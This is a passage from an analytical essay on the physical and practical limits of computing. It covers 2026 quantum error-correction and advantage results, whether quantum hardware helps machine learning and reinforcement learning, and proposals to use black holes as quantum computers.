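where p is the error rate of the physical parts and p_th is a threshold. Adding qubits increases the distance, but also adds parts that can fail. Below the threshold, larger codes are more reliable. Above it, they are worse.

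### Logical qubits in late 2026

The best published results come from Helios, a processor with 98 barium ions built by the company Quantinuum. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, stored single logical qubits in codes of three sizes:

| Code distance | Physical qubits, including checks | Logical errors per round of checks |
|---|---|---|
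| 3 | 13 | 5.5 × 10^-4 |
| 5 | 37 | 3.8 × 10^-5 |
| 7 | 73 | 5 × 10^-6 |

Each increase in distance cut the error rate by a factor of about 12. The last figure is uncertain because it is based on only three failures in 29,000 runs. Google's Willow chip, which uses superconducting circuits, had about 772 errors per million rounds in comparable tests, according to Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction*.

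Grabowska and Gunia give hardware figures that are badly out of date by comparison. They put the largest machine at 72 qubits and report forecasts that one logical qubit will need at least 1,000 physical ones. They also cite a Google experiment in which 32 extra qubits reduced the logical error rate by less than 4%.

The Helios record is for storing information, which is easier than computing with it. Lavasani and colleagues also tested operations on pairs of logical qubits, which failed about 7 times in 100,000 at distance 5. The researchers used only Clifford gates, a limited set that ordinary computers can simulate efficiently. Testing pairs at distance 7 would have taken more qubits than Helios has.

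Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with error rates of one in a trillion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026). If every increase in code distance kept dividing the error rate by 12, reaching that rate would take a distance of about 19 to 21. Each logical qubit would then need 271 to 331 physical qubits to hold its data and nearly as many for checks. The projection allows only about 300 physical qubits per logical qubit, so it seems to leave out most of the check qubits or to assume that logical qubits share them.

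Other codes pack logical qubits more tightly. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) describes a code, also tested on Helios, that holds two logical qubits in 20 data qubits. It had about 4.5 times fewer errors than a version with ten data qubits.

Counts of logical qubits can be misleading, because some codes detect errors but can't correct them. The company Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms, but its code only detects errors (Ivezic, 2026, *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*). The user has to throw away any run in which a check fails, and the share of runs that survive shrinks rapidly as programs get longer.

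### Claims of quantum advantage

Grabowska and Gunia define quantum supremacy as solving problems once thought unsolvable, and conclude that it doesn't appear feasible. The term, coined by the physicist John Preskill, means only that a quantum computer beats classical ones at some task, useful or not. Many researchers now call this quantum advantage.

Claims of quantum advantage have often been short-lived. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, in 2019, a 53-qubit processor took 200 seconds to produce random samples that a supercomputer supposedly needed 10,000 years to match. Better classical methods cut the classical time to days, then hours, then minutes, and finally produced better samples in less time than the quantum processor.

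In July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced that a 70-qubit experiment had achieved quantum advantage in about 15 minutes. By December, other researchers had simulated the experiment classically, and the experimenters had replaced it with a harder version. That month, Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, still described the original experiment as a calculation on 70 error-corrected logical qubits that ordinary computers could not practically reproduce.

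That version used 64 data qubits and 12 check qubits (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*). It detected errors without correcting them, and only about one run in 2,600 passed every check. The experimenters could guarantee a fidelity of at least 0.349, where 1 would be a perfect match to the intended state. Qiu and colleagues then produced the same number of samples on eight graphics chips in about the same time, with a guaranteed fidelity of at least 0.908.

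A separate claim is based on random circuits run on 61 qubits of a 120-qubit IBM chip. Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* that computing just one of the output weights classically would take about 10^22 operations. As in 2019, the estimate depends on known classical methods. Even if it holds up, producing random samples has no direct use in AI.

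### When error correction uses up the gain

Error correction also slows a quantum computer down, which matters most when the quantum speedup is small. In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020), Babbush, McClean and colleagues calculated how long a program has to run before a quadratic speedup makes up for slower steps. Suppose a quantum computer needs M steps of length t_Q, and a classical one needs M² steps of length t_C. The quantum computer finishes first only if M is greater than t_Q/t_C, so its program has to run for longer than t_Q²/t_C.

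The estimate is for a superconducting machine that uses the surface code, a widely studied design for flat chips. The machine can't apply a Toffoli gate directly. It has to prepare and purify a special state for each one, which takes about 170 microseconds, so a step with only 100 Toffoli gates takes 17 milliseconds. An ordinary processor core could do the same work in about 33 nanoseconds, about 500,000 times faster. At these speeds, the quantum computer would have to run for 2.4 hours to break even.

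That comparison favours the quantum computer because it assumes a very simple step and a single classical core. Against 3,000 cores working in parallel, the break-even time rises to about a year. For a more realistic optimisation problem, Babbush and colleagues calculated a break-even time of 320 days against one core, which implies about 2,600 years against 3,000 cores.

At 17 milliseconds per round, the search through 2^100 candidates would take about 480,000 years instead of ten days. If each test took 100 low-precision operations, the New Carlisle data centre, with computing power equal to 700,000 H100 chips, would finish in about 2,900 years on average. K quantum computers sharing the search would finish only √K times faster than one, so it would take about 27,000 of them to match the data centre.

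Larger speedups are much less sensitive to overhead. If a classical computer needed M⁴ steps instead of M², the break-even time for the simple example against 3,000 cores would fall from a year to about 20 seconds. The exponential speedup in factoring also outweighs the overhead. Computer Weekly's *Noisy quantum hardware could crack RSA-2048 in seven days* reports a 2025 estimate by Craig Gidney of Google that a machine with fewer than a million noisy qubits could factor a 2,048-bit number in less than a week. Numbers of this size protect much internet traffic.

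More recent estimates involve fewer qubits but rely on more optimistic assumptions. Live Science's *Quantum computers need just 10,000 qubits* reports a design with 26,000 neutral atoms that would take about seven months. The French company Alice & Bob estimates 3.14 days with 22,593 qubits of a special type, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. Its design assumes these qubits can go 100 years without a bit flip, but the company has so far achieved 44 minutes. If they go only about an hour without one, the estimate rises to 45,000 qubits.

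Later work on square-root gains mostly agrees with Babbush and colleagues. The survey *Quantum algorithms* (2023) considers such gains unlikely to be useful for the foreseeable future unless the overhead falls greatly. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) finds that classical machines still win on speed and cost at searching for inputs to SHA-256, Bitcoin's mining function. Existing hardware is far from running a useful search. *Demonstration of measurement-free universal fault-tolerant quantum computation* (2025) estimates how much physical error rates must fall before a tiny search on logical qubits beats the best classical success rate of 46%. That rate matches testing one of eight candidates, two of which are correct, and guessing among the rest if it fails.

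*Quantum-Accelerated Self-Consistent Field* (2026) notes that better error correction could change these conclusions. The break-even time is proportional to the square of t_Q, so making quantum steps ten times faster would cut it a hundredfold. But low error rates don't guarantee fast steps. Babbush and colleagues expected trapped-ion machines to run about 100 times slower than superconducting ones, which would raise the break-even time from 2.4 hours to nearly three years. Even if quantum steps were as fast as classical ones, Grover's method would only double the number of yes-or-no choices a search could handle in a given time.

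## Training a learning system on a quantum computer

Grabowska and Gunia also doubt that quantum hardware would greatly help the learning algorithms behind today's AI. A machine that computes faster does not necessarily learn better, because it may be short of examples, trials or memory, which faster gates do not supply.

The most widely studied approach, variational quantum computing, trains a quantum circuit much as programmers train a neural network. To sort film reviews into positive and negative, it would go through four steps:

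1. Load a review, converted to numbers, into the state of n qubits.
2. Run a circuit in which many of the gates rotate a qubit by an adjustable angle.
3. Measure the qubits, repeat the first two steps many times, and average the results to get the circuit's verdict.
4. Use an ordinary computer to change the angles slightly, so that the verdict moves closer to the right answer, and start again.

### Loading the data

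The weights of 20 qubits can hold about a million numbers. But each gate has only a few adjustable parameters, so setting a million arbitrary weights takes about a million gates. A simple classifier on an ordinary computer needs just one multiplication per number, so it may be nearly finished once it has read the data. Measurement destroys the loaded state, so the quantum computer has to load the data again for every run.

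Many proposals avoid this overhead by assuming a quantum random access memory, which would hold the whole dataset and look up many entries in superposition. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, point out that the conventional processors needed to run such a memory could often solve the problem themselves.

### Tang's classical algorithms

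From 2008, researchers published quantum algorithms for solving linear equations, recommending products and finding the main patterns in a dataset. Several seemed exponentially faster than any classical method. In 2018 Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm for recommendations that removed the exponential gap. Computer scientists call this dequantisation, and Tang and others soon did the same for several more quantum algorithms.

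The quantum algorithms relied on the data already being stored in a form that made loading fast. Tang noticed that this form also helps an ordinary computer. If a list x is stored with running totals of its squared entries, the computer can quickly pick entry i with probability x_i²/|x|², where |x|² is the sum of all the squares. Measuring the loaded quantum state would give entry i with the same probability.

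The computer can use such samples to estimate the inner product of two lists, x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + ..., by averaging |x|²y_i/x_i over the sampled entries of x. The average tends to the right answer, and the variance of a single sample is at most |x|²|y|². About 10,000 samples therefore give an error of around 1% of |x||y|, however long the lists are.

Dequantisation works best when a few patterns explain most of the data, as they do for customers' tastes. It leaves smaller quantum speedups in place, and nobody has found a classical algorithm that matches the quantum method for solving large, sparse systems of equations. That method still requires the quantum computer to load the data.

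### Measurements and vanishing gradients

Adjusting the circuit requires its gradient, which measures how much a small change in each angle changes the output. For common gates, the slope for one angle is exactly half the difference between the average output with that angle raised by 90 degrees and the average output with it lowered by 90 degrees. Each average takes many runs because a single run gives only one random result.

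The number of runs can grow exponentially with the number of qubits. Suppose n qubits all start as 0, and a gate rotates each one by its own angle θ_i. The output is +1 if measurement finds an even number of 1s, and −1 if it finds an odd number. Its average is

cos θ₁ × cos θ₂ × ... × cos θ_n,

and its slope with respect to the first angle is

−sin θ₁ × cos θ₂ × ... × cos θ_n.

With random starting angles, the square of each factor averages 1/2, so the typical slope is about 2^(-n/2). An estimate from M runs has a random error of about 1/√M. Just getting the error down to the size of the slope therefore takes about 2^n runs:

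| Qubits | Typical slope | Runs for one slope | Time at a million runs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 1,024 | 1 millisecond |
| 20 | 0.001 | 1.0 × 10^6 | 1 second |
| 50 | 3 × 10^-8 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 36 years |
| 100 | 9 × 10^-16 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^16 years |

Measuring the slope to within 10% would take 100 times as many runs. Methods that compare outputs instead of slopes have the same problem, because the outputs also differ by only about 2^(-n/2).

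Researchers call such a flat region a barren plateau. *A Review of Barren Plateaus in Variational Quantum Computing* (Larocca, Thanasilp and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a key obstacle to the whole approach. Barren plateaus also appear in deep circuits with random angles, which spread the state so widely over its 2^n possible weights that changing one angle hardly affects the average output.

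Designers can avoid the plateau in this example by scoring each qubit separately. Shallow circuits and well-chosen starting angles can also help. But in 2023 Marco Cerezo and colleagues argued that the structure that keeps a circuit free of plateaus often lets an ordinary computer simulate it, sometimes after a few initial measurements on quantum hardware. They did not prove that this always holds, but if it usually does, there is little reason to use a quantum computer to train many of the circuits that can be trained.

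Even without a plateau, measuring the slopes is slow. For a circuit with a million angles, estimating every slope to within 0.01 takes about 10^10 runs, or nearly three hours at a million runs per second, for each adjustment of the angles. A conventional neural network can compute all its slopes together with only a few times the computation needed to run it once.

### Learning from quantum experiments

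The best-supported advantage is in learning about quantum systems. In *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2021), the learner receives many copies of an unknown n-qubit state. The learner can measure a qubit along one of three directions, X, Y or Z, which destroys the information about the other two. The state contains a hidden pattern of directions, such as "X on the first qubit, Z on the third". If the learner measures along that pattern and multiplies the results, each +1 or −1, the product is the same 97.5% of the time. For any other pattern, the product is random.

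The learner measures all the copies, is then given two patterns, and has to say which is the hidden one. A learner who measures copies one at a time must choose measurement directions without knowing the pattern, and Huang and colleagues proved that this takes on the order of 2^n copies. A learner with a quantum memory can store one copy until the next arrives and measure the two together. Measuring each matching pair of qubits jointly gives a reading for every pattern at once, because these readings don't disturb one another as readings on a single copy do. The readings average about 0.9 for the hidden pattern and 0 for the others, so the number of pairs needed does not grow with n.

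Huang and colleagues tested this on Google's Sycamore processor, using up to 20 qubits for the state and 20 for the memory. A neural network, trained on simulations of fewer than 8 qubits, interpreted the joint measurements. The conventional method could not reach 70% accuracy on 10 or more qubits, even with 5,000 copies. This method was simpler than the best conventional one known, which needs circuits too long for such noisy hardware. But the quantum method needed fewer copies than the proven minimum for any method that measures one copy at a time.

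Tang's work does not remove this advantage. Huang and colleagues also proved that finding a property of the main component of an unknown quantum state takes on the order of 2^(n/2) single-copy experiments, but only a constant number with quantum memory. Tang's classical algorithm for a similar task assumes that the computer can look up any entry in the description of the state with extreme precision, but someone who has only copies of the state would need exponentially many measurements to get those entries.

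The advantage has therefore been both proved and measured, but only for quantum data. The experimenters also prepared the states inside the processor. Using the method on a molecule or a distant star would require sensors that can transfer a quantum state into a memory intact, and they noted that suitable sensors did not yet exist. Such sensors could greatly help an AI system do physics or chemistry, but they would not help it learn from text or photographs, which are already classical.

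### Claims for classical data

Zhao and colleagues make the strongest claim for classical data, and it concerns memory rather than speed. Their method, quantum oracle sketching, reads the data one sample at a time and stores none of it. Suppose a table gives a 0 or a 1 for each of N items, and the computer draws M samples at random. Each time it draws an item marked 1, it rotates the phase of that item's weight by a small angle, πN/M. An item comes up about M/N times, so its rotations add up to about π, which flips the sign of its weight. With a thousand items and a million samples, each item appears about 1,000 times, give or take 32, so the total rotation is within about 3% of π.

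The computer can then run a quantum algorithm as if it had the whole table in memory. Zhao and colleagues proved that the number of qubits needed to classify data, find main components or solve linear equations grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. Any classical machine that does the same from a similar number of samples needs memory that grows almost in proportion to the problem's size. The proof doesn't depend on any conjecture about computing, but it uses specially constructed hard cases to establish the classical limit.

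They also compared methods on film reviews and on gene activity in blood cells. By their calculations, fewer than 60 logical qubits could match conventional methods that stored up to a million times as many numbers. They inferred the quantum results from simulations and guarantees of accuracy, and did not run the method on a quantum computer. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, which an ordinary phone could store in about 240 megabytes.

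Saving memory doesn't save time. *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (2026) warns that preparing large classical inputs can take up most of a computation and eliminate the expected advantage. A quantum algorithm that queries the data Q times, with a total error of at most ε, needs roughly NQ²/ε samples for N items. For a million items, 100 queries and an error of 0.1, that is 10^11 samples. Each sample requires a rotation of about 20 Toffoli gates, so at the 170 microseconds per gate that Babbush and colleagues assumed, the computation would take about 11 years. Zhao and colleagues expect that running many rotations in parallel could shorten this considerably, but they acknowledge that a classical machine with enough memory might still be faster.

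Rambler's *Теоретики доказали преимущества квантовых компьютеров в системах ИИ* reports Zhao's claim that about 300 logical qubits would outperform a classical machine built from every atom in the visible universe. That comparison leaves out the time needed to read the data. Filling the classical machine would take something like 10^80 samples, and at a billion per second, the quantum computer would need 10^71 seconds to read them. A more realistic use, which the physicist Vedran Dunjko suggests in the same article, is at the Large Hadron Collider, which discards most of its data because it can't store them.

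Other positive results have been measured but not proved. SciTechDaily's *AI Meets Quantum Computing and the Predictions Get Scary Accurate* (2026) describes work at University College London on predicting chaotic systems such as turbulent fluids. A quantum computer found statistical patterns in the data that stay stable over time, and a conventional supercomputer used them to train an AI model. The model was about 20% more accurate than one trained without the patterns and needed hundreds of times less memory. The result shows that the patterns are useful, but not that a classical program couldn't have found them.

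In another experiment, nine interacting atomic spins forecast temperatures better than classical networks with thousands of nodes (Chip.pl's *Mikroskopijny układ kwantowy rozkłada na łopatki klasycznych gigantów*, 2026). The researchers fed in data, let the spins evolve naturally and read out the result, so they didn't have to train a deep circuit and avoided barren plateaus. Chip.pl calls this the first experimental proof of a real advantage in practical tasks. But the state of nine spins can be described with only 512 numbers, or about 260,000 if the description includes noise. A laptop can simulate that, so the experiment shows an advantage over particular classical networks, not over classical computers in general.

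### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives rewards and changes its behaviour to earn more of them. Grabowska and Gunia argue that quantum hardware won't bring a breakthrough because the number of interactions with the environment limits how fast an agent can learn. For example, if a robot has to fall a thousand times before it can walk, choosing each step faster won't shorten its training much.

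Dunjko, Taylor and Briegel (2018) argue in *Advances in Quantum Reinforcement Learning* that quantum hardware can do more than speed up the agent's computing only if the environment responds to superpositions of actions. Grover's search algorithm can't search a printed phone book for the same reason, since the book can't be queried in superposition. If the environment does respond this way, an agent can find a rewarded sequence of actions in roughly the square root of the usual number of attempts.

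Saggio, Asenbeck and colleagues (2021) demonstrated such a gain in *Experimental quantum speed-up in reinforcement learning agents*. They sent single photons through a programmable chip, with one part acting as the agent and another as the environment. At first the agent had a 1% chance of choosing a rewarded action. One round of a Grover-like search raised the chance to about 9%, though the agent then needed an ordinary round to confirm the reward. Averaged over 165 agents, reaching a 37% success rate took 100 rounds instead of 270. The figure of 100 allows for the confirming rounds, which the experimenters did not run. The experiment reduced the number of interactions, although Grabowska and Gunia cite it as an example of faster decision-making.

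Their argument still holds for a robot in a street or a program dealing with customers, because nobody can put such environments into superposition. Dunjko and colleagues do not claim that their method would work on everyday environments. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology* (2026) likewise says that an agent with quantum hardware but only classical communication may choose actions quadratically faster without learning faster.

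The argument fails when the environment is itself a program. A quantum computer could run the rules of Go, or an agent's internal model of the world, on many sequences of moves in superposition. The speedup would usually be only quadratic, however, so the overhead of error correction could cancel it, and conventional computers can already play millions of simulated games in parallel. An internal model also has to be accurate, and an agent in an ordinary environment can improve the model only by collecting more data from ordinary trials.

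## Black holes as computers

Squeezing Lloyd's one-kilogram computer into less space would shorten the distances its signals have to travel. At its smallest, it would be a black hole, an object so dense that nothing, not even light, can escape from inside its boundary, the horizon. Several physicists have suggested that a black hole could work as a quantum computer, and some expect advanced civilisations to build such computers.

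### Compressing the kilogram

If a black hole has no spin or electric charge, its properties depend only on its mass M. In this table, G is the gravitational constant.

| Property | Formula | One kilogram | Mass of the Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 2GM/c² | 1.5 × 10^-27 m | 3 km |
| Entropy, in bits | 4πGM²/(ħc ln 2) | 3.8 × 10^16 | 1.5 × 10^77 |
| Temperature | ħc³/(8πGMk) | 1.2 × 10^23 K | 6 × 10^-8 K |
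| Operations per second | 2Mc²/πħ | 5.4 × 10^50 | 1.1 × 10^81 |
| Lifetime | 5120πG²M³/(ħc⁴) | 8.4 × 10^-17 s | 2 × 10^67 years |

Compressing the kilogram into a black hole does not change its maximum computing speed, because under the Margolus–Levitin theorem that limit depends only on energy, which is still mc². Its memory falls to about 4 × 10^16 bits, the Bekenstein bound for such a small radius. The litre of hot radiation could hold about 560 trillion times as much.

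Because the same number of operations is spread over so few bits, each bit flips about every 7 × 10^-35 seconds. Light would need only 1.6 × 10^-35 seconds to get halfway round the horizon, so any bit can influence any other between one step and the next. This is why Lloyd calls the black hole a serial computer, unlike the litre of radiation. It could run about 10^34 successive steps per second, each using results from anywhere in the machine. The total of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second still comes from all the bits flipping at once.

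In *Quantum Foam and Quantum Gravity Phenomenology*, Ng derives a general tradeoff for computers that aren't divided into parallel parts. The number of bits multiplied by the square of the steps per second can't exceed about 10^86 per second squared. For the one-kilogram hole, this product is about 8 × 10^84, which counts as reaching the limit because Ng's argument ignores numerical factors. The argument also relies on the same limit on clock accuracy that Gambini and colleagues used, so it is no more certain than theirs.

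### Hawking radiation and the hole's lifetime

In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that quantum effects make a black hole give off heat. Its temperature is inversely proportional to its mass, M. The power it radiates is proportional to its surface area times the fourth power of its temperature, so it scales as M² × 1/M⁴ = 1/M². A shrinking hole therefore gets hotter and shrinks faster, and its lifetime is proportional to M³.

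The lifetime in the table comes from Reilly and Lloyd. At its initial speed, a one-kilogram hole would perform about 4.6 × 10^34 operations in that time, or 1.2 × 10^18 for each bit. An ordinary processor taking one step per nanosecond would need 38 years to complete 1.2 × 10^18 steps.

Published lifetimes for a one-kilogram hole differ by a factor of about 16,000:

- Ng's formula gives 5 × 10^-21 seconds. It shows only how the lifetime depends on mass, and leaves out the factor of 5120π.
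- Lloyd's 2000 paper gives about 10^-19 seconds, assuming that the hole emits between 10 and 100 kinds of particle.
- Dvali and Osmanov (2023), in *Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations*, give a formula that implies 7 × 10^-19 seconds for the hole to lose half its mass. They count about 100 kinds of particle, including each polarisation separately.
- Reilly and Lloyd's formula gives 8.4 × 10^-17 seconds, and has no factor for the number of kinds.

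A black hole emits every kind of particle that is light enough for its temperature, and at 10^23 K that includes every known particle. The second and third figures are therefore more realistic than the last. Undiscovered particles would shorten the lifetime further.

### Running a program

The proposed computer would work in four steps:

1. The user encodes the program and its data in the exact quantum state of some matter, and compresses the matter into a black hole. Matter that falls in later can carry further instructions.
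2. The hole's own dynamics transform this information.
3. The user collects the Hawking radiation as the hole evaporates.
4. The user measures the radiation and decodes the answer from correlations between its particles.

The first step, making the hole, is far beyond any known technology. Dvali and Osmanov explain that a hole as heavy as a star can form gently, when enough matter falls together under its own weight. A microscopic hole can't, because pressure stops a small lump of matter from collapsing. Its makers would have to collide particles at enormous energies. The one-kilogram hole is about 70 million times smaller than the shortest distance that the Large Hadron Collider has probed. The collision would also have to preserve the program.

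In the second step, the hole scrambles the information, spreading it until no small part of the hole reveals it. In a block of ordinary matter, each part affects only its neighbours, so a disturbance has to cross the whole block. A cube of 3.8 × 10^16 bits is about 340,000 bits wide, so scrambling it would take at least about that many steps. If any bit can affect any other, the number of disturbed bits can double at every step, so a disturbance can reach all of them in about 55 steps.

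In *Fast Scramblers* (2008), Sekino and Susskind conjectured that black holes scramble in this second way and that nothing in nature scrambles faster. The scrambling time for a one-kilogram black hole would be about 2 × 10^-34 seconds. According to *Complexity, action, and black holes* (2015), physicists have since derived the predicted time for black holes in anti-de Sitter space, a model universe with negative curvature.

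### When the answer comes out

The third step takes a long time. In 1993 the physicist Don Page treated a black hole and its radiation as two parts of one random quantum state. The smaller part of such a state looks almost completely random on its own. For example, in a typical random state of 100 qubits, the entropy of any 40 of them is within a millionth of a bit of the maximum.

At first the radiation is the smaller part of the combined system, so it reveals practically nothing about what the hole contains. Once the hole has radiated about half its entropy, the radiation becomes the larger part, and correlations within it begin to reveal the hole's contents. This moment, called the Page time, comes roughly half to two-thirds of the way through the hole's life.

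In *Black holes as mirrors* (2007), Patrick Hayden and John Preskill showed that information thrown into an old black hole can come out much sooner. In their thought experiment, Alice throws her diary into a black hole that has passed its Page time, and Bob has collected all the radiation the hole has emitted so far. Once the hole has scrambled the diary, Bob needs only slightly more bits of new radiation than the diary contains to recover it.

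An analogy with ordinary bits shows why so little is enough. Suppose Bob already knows every bit in the hole and the rule that scrambles them. If the diary is k bits long, he can work out what the hole would emit for each of the 2^k possible diaries. Each wrong diary has a 2^-(k+20) chance of matching the first k + 20 bits of output, so the chance that any of them matches is less than one in a million. In the quantum version, Bob's stored radiation takes the place of this knowledge because it is entangled with the hole.

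The result requires Bob to know the hole's exact initial state and the exact laws by which it evolves, as *Probing typical black hole microstates* (2019) points out. Hayden and Preskill proved that a decoding operation exists, but did not say how to construct it. *Quantum Information Scrambling* (2021) describes a more concrete procedure by Beni Yoshida and Alexei Kitaev. The result also depends on the kind of scrambling. *Free fermionic black holes as polarised mirrors* (2026) replaces the usual random dynamics with those of particles that don't interact, and finds that the information no longer comes out quickly.

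Even if all the conditions hold, Bob only gets back the diary Alice already had, which isn't computing. The laws of physics fix how the hole transforms its contents, so the user can choose only what goes in. To make the hole emit a particular state, the user could run those laws backwards from that state to find the right input, but that requires knowing the answer first. A useful program needs an input that makes the hole calculate something the user doesn't know, and nobody has found one. Reilly and Lloyd themselves find it hard to imagine, even in principle, how to program a black hole.

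### Whether evaporation preserves information

Every version of the scheme assumes that the radiation carries information about what fell in. But in Hawking's original calculation, the radiation is purely thermal and depends only on the hole's mass, spin and charge, so two holes that matched in all three would give the same output even if they ran different programs.

Most theoretical evidence now favours the view that black holes preserve information. *Towards the fast scrambling conjecture* (2011) summarises the argument from string theory, which can account for the entropy of some black holes. Some versions of the theory are also equivalent to a quantum system that never loses information. More recent calculations also support preservation. *Entanglement Islands and Thermodynamics of the Black Hole* (2025) finds that in one model of quantum gravity, the entropy of the radiation follows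 the curve that Page's argument predicts.

Giri and Singh (2020) disagree in *The Pollen and the Electron*. In their speculative theory, the formation of a black hole breaks the usual quantum rules, and the information survives in the radiation only at distances too short for any instrument to probe. A black hole computer would then run, but nobody could read its output. Observation can't settle the dispute yet, because a black hole with the mass of a star is colder than the cosmic microwave background and its radiation is far too faint to detect.

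### Black holes as the computers of advanced civilisations

Dvali and Osmanov claim that black holes store quantum information more efficiently than anything else, and that any sufficiently advanced civilisation would therefore use them in its computers. Their argument starts with an object of radius R, made of N particles whose wavelength is also about R:

1. To stay together, the particles must attract one another. If the attraction between each pair has strength α, the object holds together when αN is about 1.
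2. The most such an object can store is about N qubits, or 1/α. Storing more in the same space requires more particles and a weaker attraction between each pair.
3. Gravity sets a minimum for α, because it acts on everything. When the other attraction is as weak as gravity, the object has become so heavy that it is a black hole.

A black hole holds the most information that fits in a given size, but other systems can store more per kilogram. Lloyd's litre of radiation holds 560 trillion times as many bits as a black hole of the same mass. A civilisation short of energy or matter, rather than space, would have little reason to use black holes as memory.

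The gap is wider for the design Dvali and Osmanov recommend, which uses many small holes instead of a few large ones. Ten holes store ten times as much as one and take no longer to read. Merging them into one would multiply the storage by another ten, but the reading time by a thousand. For a computation lasting about a second, Dvali and Osmanov choose holes of 1,200 tonnes, each of which stores about 5 × 10^28 bits, or 5 × 10^22 per kilogram. Ordinary matter with one bit in each atomic nucleus, which Lloyd also considers, would store about 200 times as much per kilogram.

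Their account also conflicts with Lloyd's on speed. Lloyd divides the hole's whole energy among its bits. Dvali and Osmanov argue that changing one of the hole's qubits takes very little energy, which makes storage energy-efficient but processing slow. For a one-kilogram hole, they estimate that reading the memory takes about 10^-19 seconds, more than 10^15 times as long as flipping a bit in Lloyd's calculation. By then the hole has largely evaporated. If they are right, a black hole is a compact memory that can be read about once, and most of the 10^34 operations never happen.

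Dvali and Osmanov propose looking for the Hawking radiation from black-hole computers. Neutrinos are the best signal to look for because they pass through almost anything. For holes that last a second, they predict that the radiation peaks at about 48 teraelectronvolts for neutrinos and 43 for gamma rays, although their formula gives about 28 and 25 for a hole of 1,200 tonnes. They calculate that IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice, could detect the signal if the galaxy contained at least 2,500 civilisations that each used the full power of a star. More than 42,000 such civilisations would produce more neutrinos than IceCube has observed.

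These numbers assume that the civilisations use all their power to make black holes. If they use less, the signal is weaker. Other sources in space also produce neutrinos at these energies, so detecting such neutrinos would not be enough to identify a computer.

Vidal (2011), in *Black Holes*, calls black holes "attractors for intelligence". He argues that technology tends to control smaller and smaller things, and that this trend ends with control of the structure of space and time. He suggests several uses for black holes, including computing, energy, telescopes and waste disposal. He cites Lloyd as saying that the ultimate computer is a black hole, but by Lloyd's figures, compressing a computer into a black hole reduces its memory without making it faster.

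Vidal suggests that in some X-ray binaries, where a black hole or other dense object pulls gas from a companion star, a civilisation might be feeding the gas to a machine. A black hole of the size found in these systems would take more than 10^67 years to return an answer through its Hawking radiation. Vidal concedes that small black holes would be more efficient and nearly impossible to see, and that X-ray binaries may all be natural. He recommends looking for signs that something regulates the flow of gas.

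### The error bound

Reilly and Lloyd object that a black hole can't get rid of its errors. Its speed is proportional to M and its lifetime to M³, so the operations it performs grow as M⁴. Its memory grows only as M². With the formulas in the table, the totals are

- 10,240 (M/m_P)⁴ operations and
- 18 (M/m_P)² bits,

where m_P is the Planck mass, 2.2 × 10^-8 kilograms. Each error leaves a record of at least one bit, which has to stay in the memory or leave with the radiation. Over its whole life, the hole radiates only about as many bits as it can hold, and the answer has to leave by the same route. The error rate per operation therefore has to be below roughly (m_P/M)².

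For one kilogram, the limit is about 5 × 10^-16, or one error in two thousand trillion operations. Keeping the numerical factors lowers the limit to 8 × 10^-19. Identifying which operation failed takes about 66 bits, which lowers it again to about 10^-20. If the hole emits 100 kinds of particle, it lives a hundredth as long and performs a hundredth as many operations, so the last two limits rise about a hundredfold.

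Larger holes need even lower error rates. A hole with the mass of the Sun would need a rate no higher than about one error in 10^76 operations. At one error in a trillion, the rate Quantinuum hopes to reach with its logical qubits, the largest workable hole would have a mass of about 0.14 grams and hold 100 megabytes. Adding mass to keep the hole from evaporating wouldn't help, because its mass determines both how fast it operates and how fast it radiates.

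The objection depends on errors occurring at a steady rate per operation, and Reilly and Lloyd don't show that they would. A perfectly isolated quantum system makes no errors of its own. Even with the longest published lifetime, light travels only 25 nanometres before a one-kilogram hole evaporates, so nothing farther away than that when the hole forms could disturb it. The more likely sources of error are the collision that creates the hole and the user's imperfect knowledge of the hole's dynamics. The user couldn't correct either kind while the program ran, because no instrument can return information from inside the horizon.

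### Decoding the radiation

The fourth step may be the hardest. Daniel Harlow and Patrick Hayden studied it in *Quantum Computation vs. Firewalls* (2013), in response to a paradox about what happens at the horizon. *Black Hole Complementarity and the Harlow-Hayden Conjecture* (Susskind, 2013) explains the thought experiment behind the paradox. Alice extracts a qubit from an old hole's radiation. The qubit is fully entangled with a particle the hole has just emitted, and Alice carries the qubit into the hole. If the horizon is ordinary empty space, the emitted particle is also fully entangled with something just inside, but quantum mechanics doesn't allow a particle to be fully entangled with two things at once.

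Harlow and Hayden answered that Alice would run out of time. The information in her qubit is spread across the cloud of radiation, and she needs an operation that concentrates it in one place. Such an operation exists, but they conjectured that the time it takes grows exponentially with the entropy of the remaining hole. For a hole with the mass of the Sun, *The Complexity of Quantum States and Transformations* (2016), a set of lecture notes by Scott Aaronson, puts the time at about 2^(10^67) years, whereas the hole would evaporate in 10^67 years.

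Harlow and Hayden proved that if some problems in a class called SZK take a quantum computer exponential time, then so does the general decoding task. One SZK problem is to decide whether two given circuits, fed random inputs, produce nearly the same distribution of outputs or almost entirely different ones.

Computer scientists widely believe that such hard problems exist, but no one has proved it. The theorem also assumes an idealised hole whose dynamics could be any reasonably short quantum circuit. It shows that some of these circuits are hard to decode, but not whether the circuit describing real gravity is one of them. Fast scrambling makes it plausible that it is, but a hidden regularity in the dynamics could make decoding easier.

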